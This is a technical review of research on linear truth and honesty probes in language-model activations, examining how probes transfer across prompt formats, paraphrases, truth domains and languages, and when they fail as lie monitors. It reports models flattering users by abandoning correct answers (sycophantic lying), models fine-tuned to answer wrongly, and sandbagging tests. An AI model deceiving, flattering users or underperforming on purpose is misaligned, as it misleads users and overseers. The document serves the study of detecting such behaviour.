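A low floor is limited evidence. A better text classifier might find clues that Garg's missed, which would raise the floor. A probe could also beat the floor by using something other than truth that the language model learned in training, such as whether people commonly make a given claim. The floor rules out only explanations based entirely on the wording of the training sentences.

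### From bare statements to questions

Honesty evaluations usually present statements in a conversation. Poulis and colleagues compared a bare sentence, such as "The city of Paris is in France", with a prompt that places the same sentence between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". They probed the last token in both cases. For plain, negated and conjoined city statements, the directions trained on the two formats were almost perpendicular. Differently worded instructions to judge the statement gave very similar directions.

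In control experiments, replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference to this result. But when Poulis and colleagues kept the question and removed "Answer:", the direction was closely aligned with the one for bare statements, so asking about correctness was not enough to produce the change. Prompts that ended with "Answer:" but began with four random words or "Read the following sentence" also gave directions unlike those for bare statements, though the difference was smaller than with an instruction to judge the statement.

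One plausible explanation is that the last token plays a different role after "Answer:". At the end of a bare sentence, its activation may summarise the sentence. After "Answer:", the model has to reply, so the activation may mainly represent what it is about to say. The two agree when the model answers honestly but differ when it is about to lie, so only a probe that reads the belief would be useful for comparing belief with assertion. Poulis and colleagues didn't analyse the models' outputs, so their experiments can't confirm this explanation.

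A fixed probe can still work when probe directions are nearly perpendicular. Moving the probe from bare sentences to the question format caused sharp drops in AUROC at particular layers for plain and negated city statements, and large losses throughout for the counting tasks. Since the loading is w·v, a large separation v between true and false statements can compensate for poor alignment. If w has length 1, v is 20 noise standard deviations long and the cosine between them is 0.1, the loading is 2 instead of the 20 it would be with perfect alignment, but AUROC is still 0.998.

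The question format can also improve transfer. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on equations with two operations transferred only weakly to city statements when the prompts contained bare statements. When the prompts included instructions to judge the statement, the average AUROC for this transfer was 0.96. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared mostly in transfer from the counting tasks to the simpler city statements. A prompt can thus change how well a probe works across subjects, so an invariance result for bare statements may not hold for questions.

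Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, varied the wording of the question too, asking for "True" or "False", "Valid" or "Invalid", or "Yes" or "No". Their results were stable for Llama-3.1-8B but varied for Gemma-2-2B, especially in early layers. However, they trained a new probe for each wording to predict the model's answers, so even the stable results don't show that one fixed probe would work for all three.

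Most of these experiments report AUROC or cosine similarity, which leave the intercept unknown. One of Bao and colleagues' experiments gives enough information to estimate it. They trained a probe on plain statements and applied it to trivia answers generated by Llama-3.1-8B, 20 per question. Of all the answers, 55.3 percent were right. The probe classified 80.3 percent as true, and 64.1 percent of those were right. It therefore classified about 93 percent of the right answers and 65 percent of the wrong ones as true.

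In the normal model, with the threshold at 0, these rates imply

τ + λ = 1.48 and τ − λ = 0.37

so the loading is 0.55 noise standard deviations and the intercept is 0.92. The implied AUROC is 0.78. With the same loading and an intercept of 0, the probe would accept 71 percent of the right answers and only 29 percent of the wrong ones. Much of the trouble with using this probe as a filter would therefore come from the threshold, although the weak loading would still cause many errors.

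The intercept may be high because Llama-3.1-8B believes some of the wrong answers, which it produced itself, and not because of a flaw in the probe. An evaluator could check this by screening the answers with neutral questions. If the intercept were still high after screening, the change from plain statements to questions and answers would be a better explanation.

### A paraphrase test on models trained to answer wrongly

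*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* reports that a probe, though not an ordinary truth probe, failed almost completely on reworded TruthfulQA questions. In the normal model, the drop in AUROC means that the loading fell from at least 2.4 noise standard deviations to between 0.04 and 0.16. This looks like the clearest evidence that a small change of wording can defeat a probe, but how far it applies to other probes depends on what this one had learned.

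Zolfaghari trained two versions of each of five language models, one to give correct answers and the other to give plausible but wrong ones. Both were trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, to a frozen model. The probe then had to distinguish activations of the "honest" version from those of the "dishonest" version. It could succeed by detecting whether the text was correct, which behaviour the model had learned, or which adapter was attached. The training didn't establish that the dishonest version still believed the correct answers, so the experiment doesn't test for lying.

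Before fine-tuning, probes separated the correct and incorrect answers with AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.84, so some of the signal came from the text or from how the models already represented it. Zolfaghari also trained pairs of adapters on random data unrelated to honesty. Probes distinguished the adapters in each pair with AUROCs of about 0.99 to 1.00, so fine-tuning leaves a trace strong enough to produce a near-perfect score on its own.

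The direction of this trace overlapped little with the honesty direction, with average cosines between 0.02 and 0.05. This is some evidence that the probe had learned more than the identity of the adapters. It isn't conclusive, because the random-data experiment compared a different pair of adapters. The honest and dishonest adapters could have had a distinguishing trace of their own that pointed in another direction.

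The same kind of probe transferred well to exam questions from other subjects, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 for four of the five models and 0.91 for the smallest. It is hard to see why a direction would still work when the questions change from common misconceptions to college physics, but fail when a few words are replaced with synonyms. A probe that had learned to recognise the adapters should have worked in both cases, since the adapters are present whatever the question.

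The adapters may have caused the drop in AUROC. Zolfaghari notes that those in the paraphrase test may have been configured differently from those in the main experiment, because the original computing environment was lost. If the probe had learned the trace of one pair of adapters, it might fail on another pair even with identical questions. This would also explain why every kind of paraphrase reduced AUROC by about the same amount. The published results don't show whether this explanation or the earlier one, that the direction depends on how the training questions were phrased, is right. Running the original questions through the adapters used for the paraphrases would separate the two. An AUROC still near 1 would mean that the rewording caused the drop, while one near 0.55 would point to the adapters.

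## Experiments that refit probes and compare their directions

When a fixed probe fails on new text, true and false statements may still differ along some other direction in activation space. Refitting the probe tests for this. As before, let v be half the difference between the average activations of true and false statements in a condition, and let C be the covariance matrix of the noise around those averages. If the noise is normal, a fixed probe with weights w has

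AUROC = Φ(√2 × w·v / √(wᵀCw))

where wᵀCw is the variance of the noise in the probe's scores. The best linear probe for the condition has w = C⁻¹v, which gives

AUROC = Φ(√2 × √(vᵀC⁻¹v))

The second formula contains no w. If a well-trained new probe also fails, the model's representation must have changed, because true and false statements are now closer together relative to the noise. This conclusion applies only to the layer and token that the researcher reads.

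### Refitted probes on distorted text

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, refitted probes on altered versions of four benchmarks: Azaria and Mitchell's True-False set of simple statements, and MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, whose questions they paired with candidate answers. They added typos or stray punctuation, negated the statements, inverted the word order in the style of Yoda, or machine-translated the text into French and Spanish. For each version, they trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the last token's activation. They also showed the model six examples and asked it directly whether each statement was correct. The ten models came from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families and had 1 to 70 billion parameters.

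On the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B. Haller and colleagues then measured how AUROC changed with perplexity, which is

exp(average of −ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token. A text full of surprising tokens has a high perplexity, so they used it as a proxy for how little the text resembles the training data. The slopes for True-False were mostly negative.

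| Model | Linear probe | Neural network probe | Model's own answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that models distinguish true from false partly by superficial resemblance to their training data. The direction of the slopes supports this conclusion, but their sizes are hard to interpret. A standardised slope with one predictor equals the correlation, so it can't go below −1, yet the slope for Llama-3.1-70B on MMLU is −5.30. They may have standardised over a wider set of results than the points used to fit each slope. A flat slope isn't always a sign of a robust probe, because a probe that never worked on the original text has no performance to lose. They left Llama-3.2-1B out of their comparison of model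 sizes for this reason, as its original AUROC was only 0.59.

For Llama-3.1-70B, the probes deteriorated faster than the model's own answers. If the slopes in a table row share a scale, the model still correctly classified many distorted statements that the refitted probes got wrong, so some of the information must have survived elsewhere in the model. Haller and colleagues chose each probe's layer using the original statements and kept that layer for the distorted ones. A model may need more layers to process a distorted statement, so a probe at a later layer might have done better. Inverting the word order also changes the last word, and the probes use the activations at that position.

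The models' ignorance of the facts can't explain the decline. Haller and colleagues repeated the MMLU analysis using only questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly. AUROC was higher throughout but fell about as fast, with a slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53 for all questions. However, the model may have failed to recognise a familiar question once it was full of typos.

Negation barely affected the refitted probes. Levinstein and Herrmann's fixed probes had failed on negated statements, so Haller and colleagues attribute that failure to the trained probe rather than the representation. In this report's terms, negation can preserve configural invariance while breaking metric invariance. However, Poulis and colleagues found that fixed probes recovered on negated city statements by the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Haller and colleagues tested only the middle and later layers of that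 model, where a fixed probe might also have worked.

### What perplexity leaves out

A distortion that raises perplexity could also lower AUROC for reasons other than unfamiliarity. For example, changing one letter turns "Iran" into "Iraq", which may make the label wrong, and a typo can split a common word into rare tokens. Haller and colleagues checked perplexity as a proxy for unfamiliarity against the public training data of the OLMo models. Across the versions of True-False, perplexity had a correlation of −0.69 with how often the text's word sequences appeared in that data. This supports using perplexity to measure unfamiliarity, but it doesn't separate unfamiliarity from the other effects of a distortion.

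Length is another problem, because perplexity depends on the average of −ln p over tokens. If a typo adds 7 to the sum of −ln p, perplexity doubles in a 10-token statement (e^0.7 ≈ 2.01) but rises by less than 4 percent in a 200-token question. The slope will therefore look steeper for long questions unless the harm to AUROC shrinks just as quickly with length.

The results by topic fit this explanation. Haller and colleagues give high school world history as an example of knowledge that degrades sharply, and note that topics with long texts sometimes do worse. In their full list of MMLU topics, the five with the longest texts (three history courses, professional law and professional medicine) also have the steepest slopes, from −1.42 to −2.25. The models' knowledge of history may therefore be no more fragile than their knowledge of marketing.

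Translation lowered AUROC without measurably raising perplexity, so two conditions can have the same perplexity and very different separability. Comparisons within one kind of distortion are easier to interpret. As Haller and colleagues added more typos or punctuation, AUROC fell in proportion to the rise in perplexity. This is better evidence of a gradual loss of separability than a line fitted to typos, negations and translations together.

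### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth instead of the wording. They built sets of true and false statements of five types:

- definitional, such as what a triangle is,
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water,
- logical, such as what follows from two premises,
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in Tolkien's story,
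- ethical, such as whether an action is wrong.

They added two sets about lying. For the sycophantic set, they first asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who had already stated an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user, which Llama-3.3-70B did 8.5 percent of the time. For the expectation-inverted set, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and followed this with true or false statements. They counted the *true* statements as lies, because the user would expect false ones.

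The probes were logistic regressions on layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, averaged over the tokens of the reply. Within each domain, AUROC was above 0.95. Probes trained on one of the five truth types worked well on the others and on some earlier tests where models had a reason to deceive, but they scored only about 0.55 on both new sets about lying. A probe trained on all domains together did about as well on each as the best single-domain probe.

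The failure on expectation-inverted lying partly depends on how honesty is defined. If honesty means agreement between assertion and belief, a model that says something true and believes it is honest, even when someone has asked it to play a liar. A perfect truth probe should therefore score close to 0 on this set, and a probe for meeting the user's expectations close to 1. The score of 0.55 is close to neither. Probes trained on the inverted set scored about 0.28 on the truth types, so their direction was partly reversed.

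The labels in the sycophantic set are closer to the usual meaning of honesty, but the set has a different confound. The model's reply always matched the user's answer, which contradicted the model's original answer in the lying examples and agreed with it in the honest ones. A probe trained on these examples could detect that the user disagrees with the model's original answer without detecting a lie. Adding examples where the user disagrees but the model keeps its original answer would separate disagreement from lying.

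Format could also explain some of the poor transfer to sycophancy, since the truth sets contain full claims and the sycophantic replies mostly name a letter. It doesn't easily explain why probes for the non-ethical truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, which haven't been trained as chat assistants, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that chat training separates sycophantic lying from other falsehoods, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The first suggestion fits the results, although the Qwen models showed the effect only with stronger regularisation. The second is still speculative because nobody reversed the separation to see whether sycophancy fell.

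Ying and colleagues also argue that poor transfer from one domain to another, often taken to mean that no general direction exists, shows only that the particular probe didn't find one. Their counterexample is the probe trained on all domains. Good transfer also doesn't rule out additional directions that work in only one domain.

### Which cosine predicts transfer?

Researchers often compare refitted probes by the cosine between their weights. Ying and colleagues found that this cosine explained 56 percent of the variation in AUROC across pairs of domains, while a version that accounts for the covariance of the activations explained 98 percent.

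The weighted version has a simple meaning. Let two probes, A and B, score the same test statements, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of those statements' activations. The scores have covariance w_AᵀΣw_B and variances w_AᵀΣw_A and w_BᵀΣw_B, so their correlation is

r = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

This is exactly the measure that Ying and colleagues call Mahalanobis cosine similarity. Without Σ, the formula gives the plain cosine.

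Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 0.01 along another. Probes with weights (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) have a plain cosine of −0.98, which makes them look almost exactly opposite. But the second axis contributes almost nothing to the two probes' scores, which have a correlation of +0.98. In Ying and colleagues' data, fewer than 200 of the 8,192 dimensions carried most of the variation, so a plain cosine could easily reflect weights that have no practical effect.

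Ying and colleagues leave the reason for the close fit to future work, but much of it follows from algebra. If B is the best linear probe for the test domain, then Σw_B is proportional to v. The numerator of r is therefore proportional to w_A·v, which is the loading of probe A in the test domain. It also follows that

ρ_A = r × ρ_B

where ρ_A and ρ_B are the correlations of each probe's scores with the truth labels. With normal noise and equal numbers of true and false statements,

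AUROC = Φ(√2 × ρ / √(1 − ρ²))

If ρ_B is 0.9, probe A's results are as follows.

| Weighted cosine r | AUROC of probe A |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.998 |

This is close to a straight line, so an R² of 0.98 is roughly what one would expect whenever the refitted probes work well, whatever property they measure. Ying and colleagues got values from 0.96 to nearly 1 with simulated data. The weighted cosine also can't predict transfer to a domain without labels, because training probe B requires those labels. It is more useful for explaining why a probe failed to transfer, and for showing that a low plain cosine doesn't establish such a failure.

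Two logistic regression probes can have a low plain cosine between their weights even if the classes differ along the same line. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares directions from 150 probes covering 25 tasks. Weights from different training folds had a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84 for the least similar pair, compared with 0.99 for differences between class averages. The weights also pointed far from the class differences, because logistic regression uses some dimensions only to cancel noise.

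### Nearly perpendicular directions across tasks

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from plain cosines between probe directions. They trained probes on seven question-answering datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, and pairs with higher cosines transferred better (correlation 0.59). Probes for factual recall worked on one another's datasets, but those for biology and mathematics mostly did not transfer.

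"Orthogonal" is a strong word for cosines up to 0.5, which correspond to angles as small as 60 degrees. In the 3,584 dimensions of their main model, Qwen2.5-7B, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 would be clear evidence that two directions have something in common. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower cosines for five models on science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA, with no pair above 0.31 and most below 0.17 in absolute size. These are plain cosines too, so they don't establish how well the probes transfer.

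The two research groups also measured different constructs. Azizian and colleagues labelled a model's own answers as correct or incorrect. A model that answers wrongly by mistake is still honest, and its probe score may reflect uncertainty about a calculation or a half-remembered name. There is less reason to expect a single direction to represent these kinds of uncertainty than to represent the truth of simple statements.

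Their strongest evidence comes from probe performance rather than cosines between directions. When they trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh. A probe restricted to combinations of the other six tasks' directions didn't close the gap, and neither did a more complex model that chose among 16 small neural networks. A direction common to all seven tasks should have done better in these tests.

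Thresholds also transferred poorly. On tasks absent from the training data, the probes accepted 34 percent of incorrect answers on average, and at least 69 percent in the worst fifth of cases. Azizian and colleagues reduced the average to 9 percent by recalibrating the threshold with data from several tasks, but the probes then accepted only 24 percent of correct answers. These error rates reflect both weak loadings and shifted intercepts. Recalibration can correct only the intercepts, because changing the threshold doesn't change how a probe ranks answers.

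### Removing general and specific directions

To find out which directions domains share, Ying and colleagues removed them one at a time. They trained a probe on all domains, scaled w to length 1, and replaced every activation h with

h − (w·h)w

In one experiment, researchers trained a probe, removed the component of the activations along its direction, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this to get five mutually perpendicular directions. The first classified between 85 and 100 percent of examples correctly, depending on the domain, and later ones also worked across domains.

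Next, Ying and colleagues removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth. Finally, they trained probes on one domain at a time. These probes still worked in their own domain but mostly scored near chance elsewhere. They conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist.

Because there are several perpendicular general directions, "the" truth direction is not unique, and probes trained in different settings could learn different mixtures of them. The specific directions are harder to interpret. The procedure removes what domains share, so whatever remains is bound to transfer poorly. It could be a special representation of, say, fictional truth, or it could reflect clues in how Gemini, which generated most of the statements, worded the false ones. A classifier given only the wording, like Garg's, could help detect such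 clues.

In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues used LEACE, a method that makes one set of labels undetectable by any linear probe while changing the activations as little as possible. After they erased one truth type, new probes for the other types still worked perfectly in their own domains but transferred to only some of the remaining domains. A statistical model of these results assigned the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains. This suggests overlapping families of truth directions rather than one universal direction or a separate one for every domain.

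Ying and colleagues then tested whether the directions affected answers to 1,024 factual questions. They added each direction to Llama-8B's activations at layer 15 and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. Specific directions raised this difference by an average of 0.05, which increased the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5 percent. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduced those odds by about 7 percent. The general direction made both answers more probable, but it raised the wrong answer's probability more.

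These effects are small, and the test favours specific directions trained on factual statements. The general direction also had to cover sycophancy, and the direction for sycophancy alone did even more harm to factual answers. The choice of weights may also explain the result, since Marks and Tegmark had found that differences between class averages changed answers more than logistic regression weights did. Repeating the experiment with class averages would show whether the result comes from the general direction or from the method used to find it.

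The general direction does well on Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria of accuracy and uniformity but poorly on use. It could still work as a monitor, since a monitor only has to read the activations. But it would be weak evidence that the model's answers depend on a single internal representation of whether a statement is true.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

The probes described so far assume that every statement is either true or false for the model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third class of statements, which use invented names. No model can have learned whether "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is true, because neither place exists. They wrote statements of all three kinds about cities, medicines and word meanings, and tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

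Probes trained only on true and false statements often classified invented statements as true or false with high confidence, even though a calibration step allowed them to abstain. This matters for honesty evaluations because a model that makes up an answer may be bluffing without holding any belief that the answer contradicts. A low truth score therefore doesn't show that the model believes the opposite.

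Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained a new probe with separate directions for "true", "false" and "neither". The probe combines the scores of all tokens in a sentence. It performed better than the two-class probes, including on new datasets. The "true" and "false" directions were not opposites. Their effective rank was 1.93, on a measure that is 1 for directions on a single line and 2 for perpendicular directions of equal length.

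On the usual definition, an effective rank of 1.93 corresponds to an angle of about 120 degrees between directions that point partly away from each other, which is the angle three equally distant clusters would produce. If the invented statements lay midway between true and false, the angle would be 180 degrees. The result therefore suggests that "neither" is the third corner of a triangle. It isn't evidence against a single truth direction for statements on which a model has a belief, because the averages of two classes always lie on one line.

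An invented name may also be detectable as an odd string of letters. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* by adding statements about fiction, such as one giving the location of SpongeBob's home town. Models have probably seen such statements in training. The researchers relabelled either the fictional or the invented statements as true, refitted the probe, and measured the share of real truths it no longer classified as true. The median share across 21 models was below 8 percent for every set of statements.

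Dies and colleagues also put 100 fictional or invented statements in the prompt and asked the models about real facts. The models typically stopped accepting about half of the real facts about cities as true after reading invented statements, and about a quarter after reading fictional ones. The paper describes both experiments as tests of belief stability, but only the second changes what the model reads. The first changes the labels and leaves the activations the same. Adding examples to the "true" class also tends to make a probe more willing to call things true, so the small number of losses in the first experiment is unsurprising. Applying the original probe to the activations from the second experiment would show whether the model's representation had changed along with its answers.

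In a smaller study, *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B a set of 85 prompts containing contradictions, paradoxes, open conceptual puzzles and coherent statements. One probe separated the coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) of 0.79. Another predicted the model's own verdict with a balanced accuracy of 0.92. The second figure is imprecise because the model called only 12 prompts coherent, but the comparison illustrates how a probe for a property can differ from a probe for the answer the model is about to give. Lee also notes that every coherent statement was a control written to accompany an incoherent one, so the first probe may have learned some feature of the controls other than coherence.

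### One construct or a sum of several?

A probe that works in every domain may seem to have found something the domains share. But this doesn't follow. Let seven domains have perpendicular vectors v₁ to v₇ of equal length. There is then no common truth direction at all, yet a probe with

w = v₁ + v₂ + … + v₇

has the same positive loading in each domain. If each v is 4 noise standard deviations long, a separate probe has an AUROC of almost exactly 1. The summed probe picks up noise from all seven directions, so its loading falls to 4/√7 = 1.5 noise standard deviations, but its AUROC is still 0.98. In thousands of dimensions, there is plenty of room for such sums.

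Azizian and colleagues found something similar in real activations. A probe trained on all seven of their tasks performed about as well as one made by adding the weights of the seven separate probes, and both were slightly worse than the separate probes. They take this as further evidence that the directions are nearly perpendicular. But a sum of similar directions would also work well, so their failed transfers to an unseen task are better evidence.

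A probe that uses a shared direction still works on an unseen domain, while a probe that sums unrelated directions has no loading there and scores 0.5. By this test, the five truth types have much in common, since a probe trained on any one of them works on the rest. Sycophantic lying shares much less with them, especially in chat models. The probe trained on everything probably combines a broad truth component with components specific to the lying sets.

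The expectation-inverted labels make it even less likely that the joint probe measures a single construct. The probe must score true statements higher than false ones for ordinary facts, but lower after the instruction to play a dishonest person. A probe for "does what the prompt calls for" could fit both sets of labels. But in the sandbagging tests, where the prompt encourages a model to underperform, that probe would give high scores to lies that should get low scores according to the labels. No property as simple as truth, honesty or obedience fits all the labels, even though the joint probe predicts them well.

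Mendozza and Søgaard found domain-consistent directions that, unlike Ying and colleagues' general direction, reliably changed the models' behaviour, which offers some support for a more unified picture. The results were most encouraging for individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. But calibrated probes and tests across datasets showed only moderate coherence, which suggests that a probe can rank statements correctly in many domains and still give related statements inconsistent probabilities.

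Psychometricians often describe such data with one general factor and several group factors, such as reading skill for the word problems in an arithmetic test. For probes, the general factor could be truth across the five types, with a group factor for sycophancy. An evaluator who reports a single joint score would need to know how much of it comes from each factor, because training that reduced sycophancy could improve a model's honesty score even if the model lied just as often about everything else.

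## Experiments that carry probes across languages

Translation replaces every token in a statement and changes the word order, whereas a typo or an added "not" affects only a token or two. The claim "Colorado shares border with Wyoming" ends with the name of a state in English and with the verb in Turkish, so a probe that reads the last word gets different information in the two languages. The model may also have learned a fact in English but not in Amharic, or the translator may have made a mistake. A lower AUROC in Amharic could therefore come from the probe, the model or the test items.

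Even the tokeniser can cause a failure. While setting up the experiments for *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) found that one tokeniser silently dropped all non-Latin script, leaving every Arabic, Chinese and Russian prompt empty. Identical prompts get identical scores and therefore an AUROC of 0.5, which looks the same as ignorance on the model's part.

There are also reasons to expect probes to transfer. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) traces facts to similar layers whatever the language, and proposes that the activation for "the capital of Canada" in Dutch is a sum:

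h = h_Ottawa + h_Dutch

Mixing the activations of two languages reduced accuracy only slightly, which is consistent with this additive account. If the sum were exact, switching to Dutch would add the constant w·h_Dutch to every probe score and leave the gap between true and false statements unchanged. The probe would then have metric but not scalar invariance, and only its threshold would need to be adjusted.

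### Matched claims in eight languages

The most direct test would be to train a truth probe on English statements and apply it unchanged to translations of other statements. Such tests are rare. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler tested their English-trained probes on German translations, but German is closely related to English and common in training data.

Ahmad and colleagues came close, with 1,500 claims in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. Half the claims were true. They asked eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters about each claim in its own language, but the permitted answers were always the English words TRUE and FALSE. They scored a model's verdict as

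s = (w_TRUE − w_FALSE)·h

where h is the final activation and w_TRUE and w_FALSE are the model's output weights for the two words. The weights are the same in every language, so the verdict works like a fixed linear probe built into the model. They also refitted probes on earlier layers in each language.

| AUROC | English, eight models | Other languages, eight models | Arabic, Llama-3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
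| Model's own verdict | 0.870 | 0.823 | 0.523 |
| Refitted probe | 0.935 | 0.910 | 0.871 |

In every language, some direction separates true claims from false ones, which is configural invariance. The model's verdicts degrade more outside English than the refitted probes do, so the output weights probably rely on a direction that works better in English than in other languages. In Arabic, a small model might also give an Arabic answer word more probability than TRUE or FALSE, in which case comparing those two would reveal little about its verdict. Scoring Arabic answer words would test this.

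Ahmad and colleagues then tried to correct the verdicts by changing the activations. They subtracted the other language's average activation, rotated the result to match the English activations for the same claims, and added the English average. They fitted this correction on 750 claims, applied it at up to three layers, and tested it on the other 750 claims. Average AUROC outside English rose from 0.823 to 0.859, and AUROC for Llama-3.2-3B in Arabic rose from 0.523 to 0.841. Pairing the translations with the wrong English claims before fitting the rotation made AUROC much worse, so the gain depended on matching the content. Fitting the rotation requires no truth labels, but choosing the layers does.

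Rotation alone achieved 74 percent of the full gain, and the shift in averages alone achieved 43 percent. The shift can't directly change how a linear probe ranks examples, but it is applied in the middle of the model, and the later layers are nonlinear. A difference in intercepts at one layer can therefore become a difference in ranking at a later layer.

All 1,500 claims come from 18 templates such as "S shares border with O", although Ahmad and colleagues describe them as a mix of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts. Of these claims, 573 are about twin cities, and a model may not know many of the pairings. The translations come from an existing dataset, and Ahmad and colleagues did not review them. The Polish template leaves out case endings, so the false claim that Croatia borders Bulgaria is ungrammatical, while the true one about Wyoming is grammatical because "Wyoming" doesn't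 change its form. If such errors were more common in false claims, a refitted probe could detect bad grammar instead of falsehood.

Successful transfer to another language wouldn't rule this out either. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that grammaticality probes trained on English also work to some extent in other languages, so transfer isn't specific to truth. *SWORD* (2026) has statements in eight languages, covering 500 facts and four distortions of each. These would suit a stricter test, but the paper examines models' answers, not their activations.

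### A negation direction that works in other languages

Ahmad and colleagues had to rotate the activations to align the languages. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) found that a direction for negation carries over between languages without rotation. They wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in a negation, such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and the same sentence without "not". They averaged the difference in activations over 150 such pairs to get a negation direction each for English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese.

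They then added this direction to a model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model translated new sentences. They counted a success when the translation gained or lost its negation and otherwise kept its content. With three models, they applied the English direction to Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, none of which they had used to find or tune it. It added a negation in 86 to 100 percent of cases and removed one in 88 to 99 percent. A typical random direction never worked. The English direction also affected negation expressed without the word "not". Models had translated 44 negated Chinese sentences with words such as "unwilling", and subtracting the direction reversed the meaning of 68 percent of these translations.

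Despite these high success rates, the directions for different languages were not the same, with cosines of 0.48 to 0.82 (angles of about 61 to 35 degrees). Nguyen and colleagues added the direction at two, four or six times its natural length. If an English and a French direction are equally long and have a cosine of 0.48, adding four times the English one moves the activation 1.9 times as far along the French one as a French negation would. Strong steering can therefore make up for poor alignment, but a probe that only reads the activations would lose about half its loading at that cosine.

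The study is about polarity, not truth, but it suggests that problems with negation could also carry over from one language to another. If a truth probe trained on affirmative English sentences reverses on negated English ones, researchers should check whether it also reverses on negated French ones.

### Supplied answers in French, Bangla and Amharic

Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MULTIHALUDET*, gave models a question with a ready-made answer and tried to detect from the activations whether the answer was wrong. They translated two English datasets with Gemini 2.5 Flash and kept the English labels. Their detector summarises each layer with statistics such as the size and spread of the activations, then passes these to a neural network and an ensemble of six classifiers, so it isn't a linear probe. The AUROCs for Mistral-7B were as follows.

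| Dataset | English | French | Bangla | Amharic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HaluEval | 0.984 | 0.962 | 0.891 | 0.785 |
| TriviaQA | 0.983 | 0.955 | 0.876 | 0.758 |

Alvi and colleagues attribute the decline to the small amount of each language in the models' training data. They call the result cross-lingual generalisation, but don't make clear whether they applied the English detector unchanged or trained a new one in each language. The Amharic result would show that the activations themselves separate right from wrong answers less well only if the detector was trained on Amharic. In the TriviaQA set, the right answers come from the dataset and the wrong ones from a small language model, so the detector may partly distinguish answers by their source.

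Translation errors could explain some of the decline. If a share ε of the translated items in each class has the wrong label, an AUROC of A falls to

A′ = 0.5 + (1 − 2ε)(A − 0.5)

For HaluEval, wrong labels on 2.3 percent of the items would explain the whole difference between English and French. For the difference between English and Amharic, the figure is about 21 percent. Alvi and colleagues checked 600 translations and found problems in 4 percent, not all of which would change a label. Translation errors could therefore explain the French result but are a poor explanation for the Amharic one.

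### Detecting a model's own errors

Most multilingual work trains detectors on the model's own answers. These detectors measure error rather than lying. This approach also loses the advantage of matched statements, because the model may answer the same question correctly in English and incorrectly in Hindi.

Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, studied Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many people in South Asia type. The study used 1,190 English and 2,242 Hindi questions, each with a passage containing the answer. Singh made the Hinglish version by replacing content words in the Hindi passages and questions with English ones from a dictionary, aiming for 40 percent. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions. Singh counted an answer as faithful if its words overlapped enough with those of a reference answer.

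Probes trained on English or Hindi then classified the Hinglish answers without refitting, with AUROCs between 0.876 and 0.991. Hindi-trained probes did better than English-trained ones for all three models, at both the last prompt token and the last answer token. On average across these six combinations of model and token position, English-trained probes scored 0.034 lower than probes refitted on Hinglish, and Hindi-trained probes scored 0.010 higher.

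The test items help explain why the fixed probe, surprisingly, beat the refitted ones. Every Hinglish question is an altered version of a Hindi question in the training set, while the English set can cover at most 1,190 of the 2,242. Singh tested the refitted probes only on questions left out of their training data. There were also very few faithful answers to learn from. Mistral answered faithfully 61 percent of the time in English but less than 1 percent of the time in Hindi and Hinglish, with only 17 faithful answers in Hindi. With about 20 faithful answers, an AUROC of 0.94 has a standard error of roughly 0.035.

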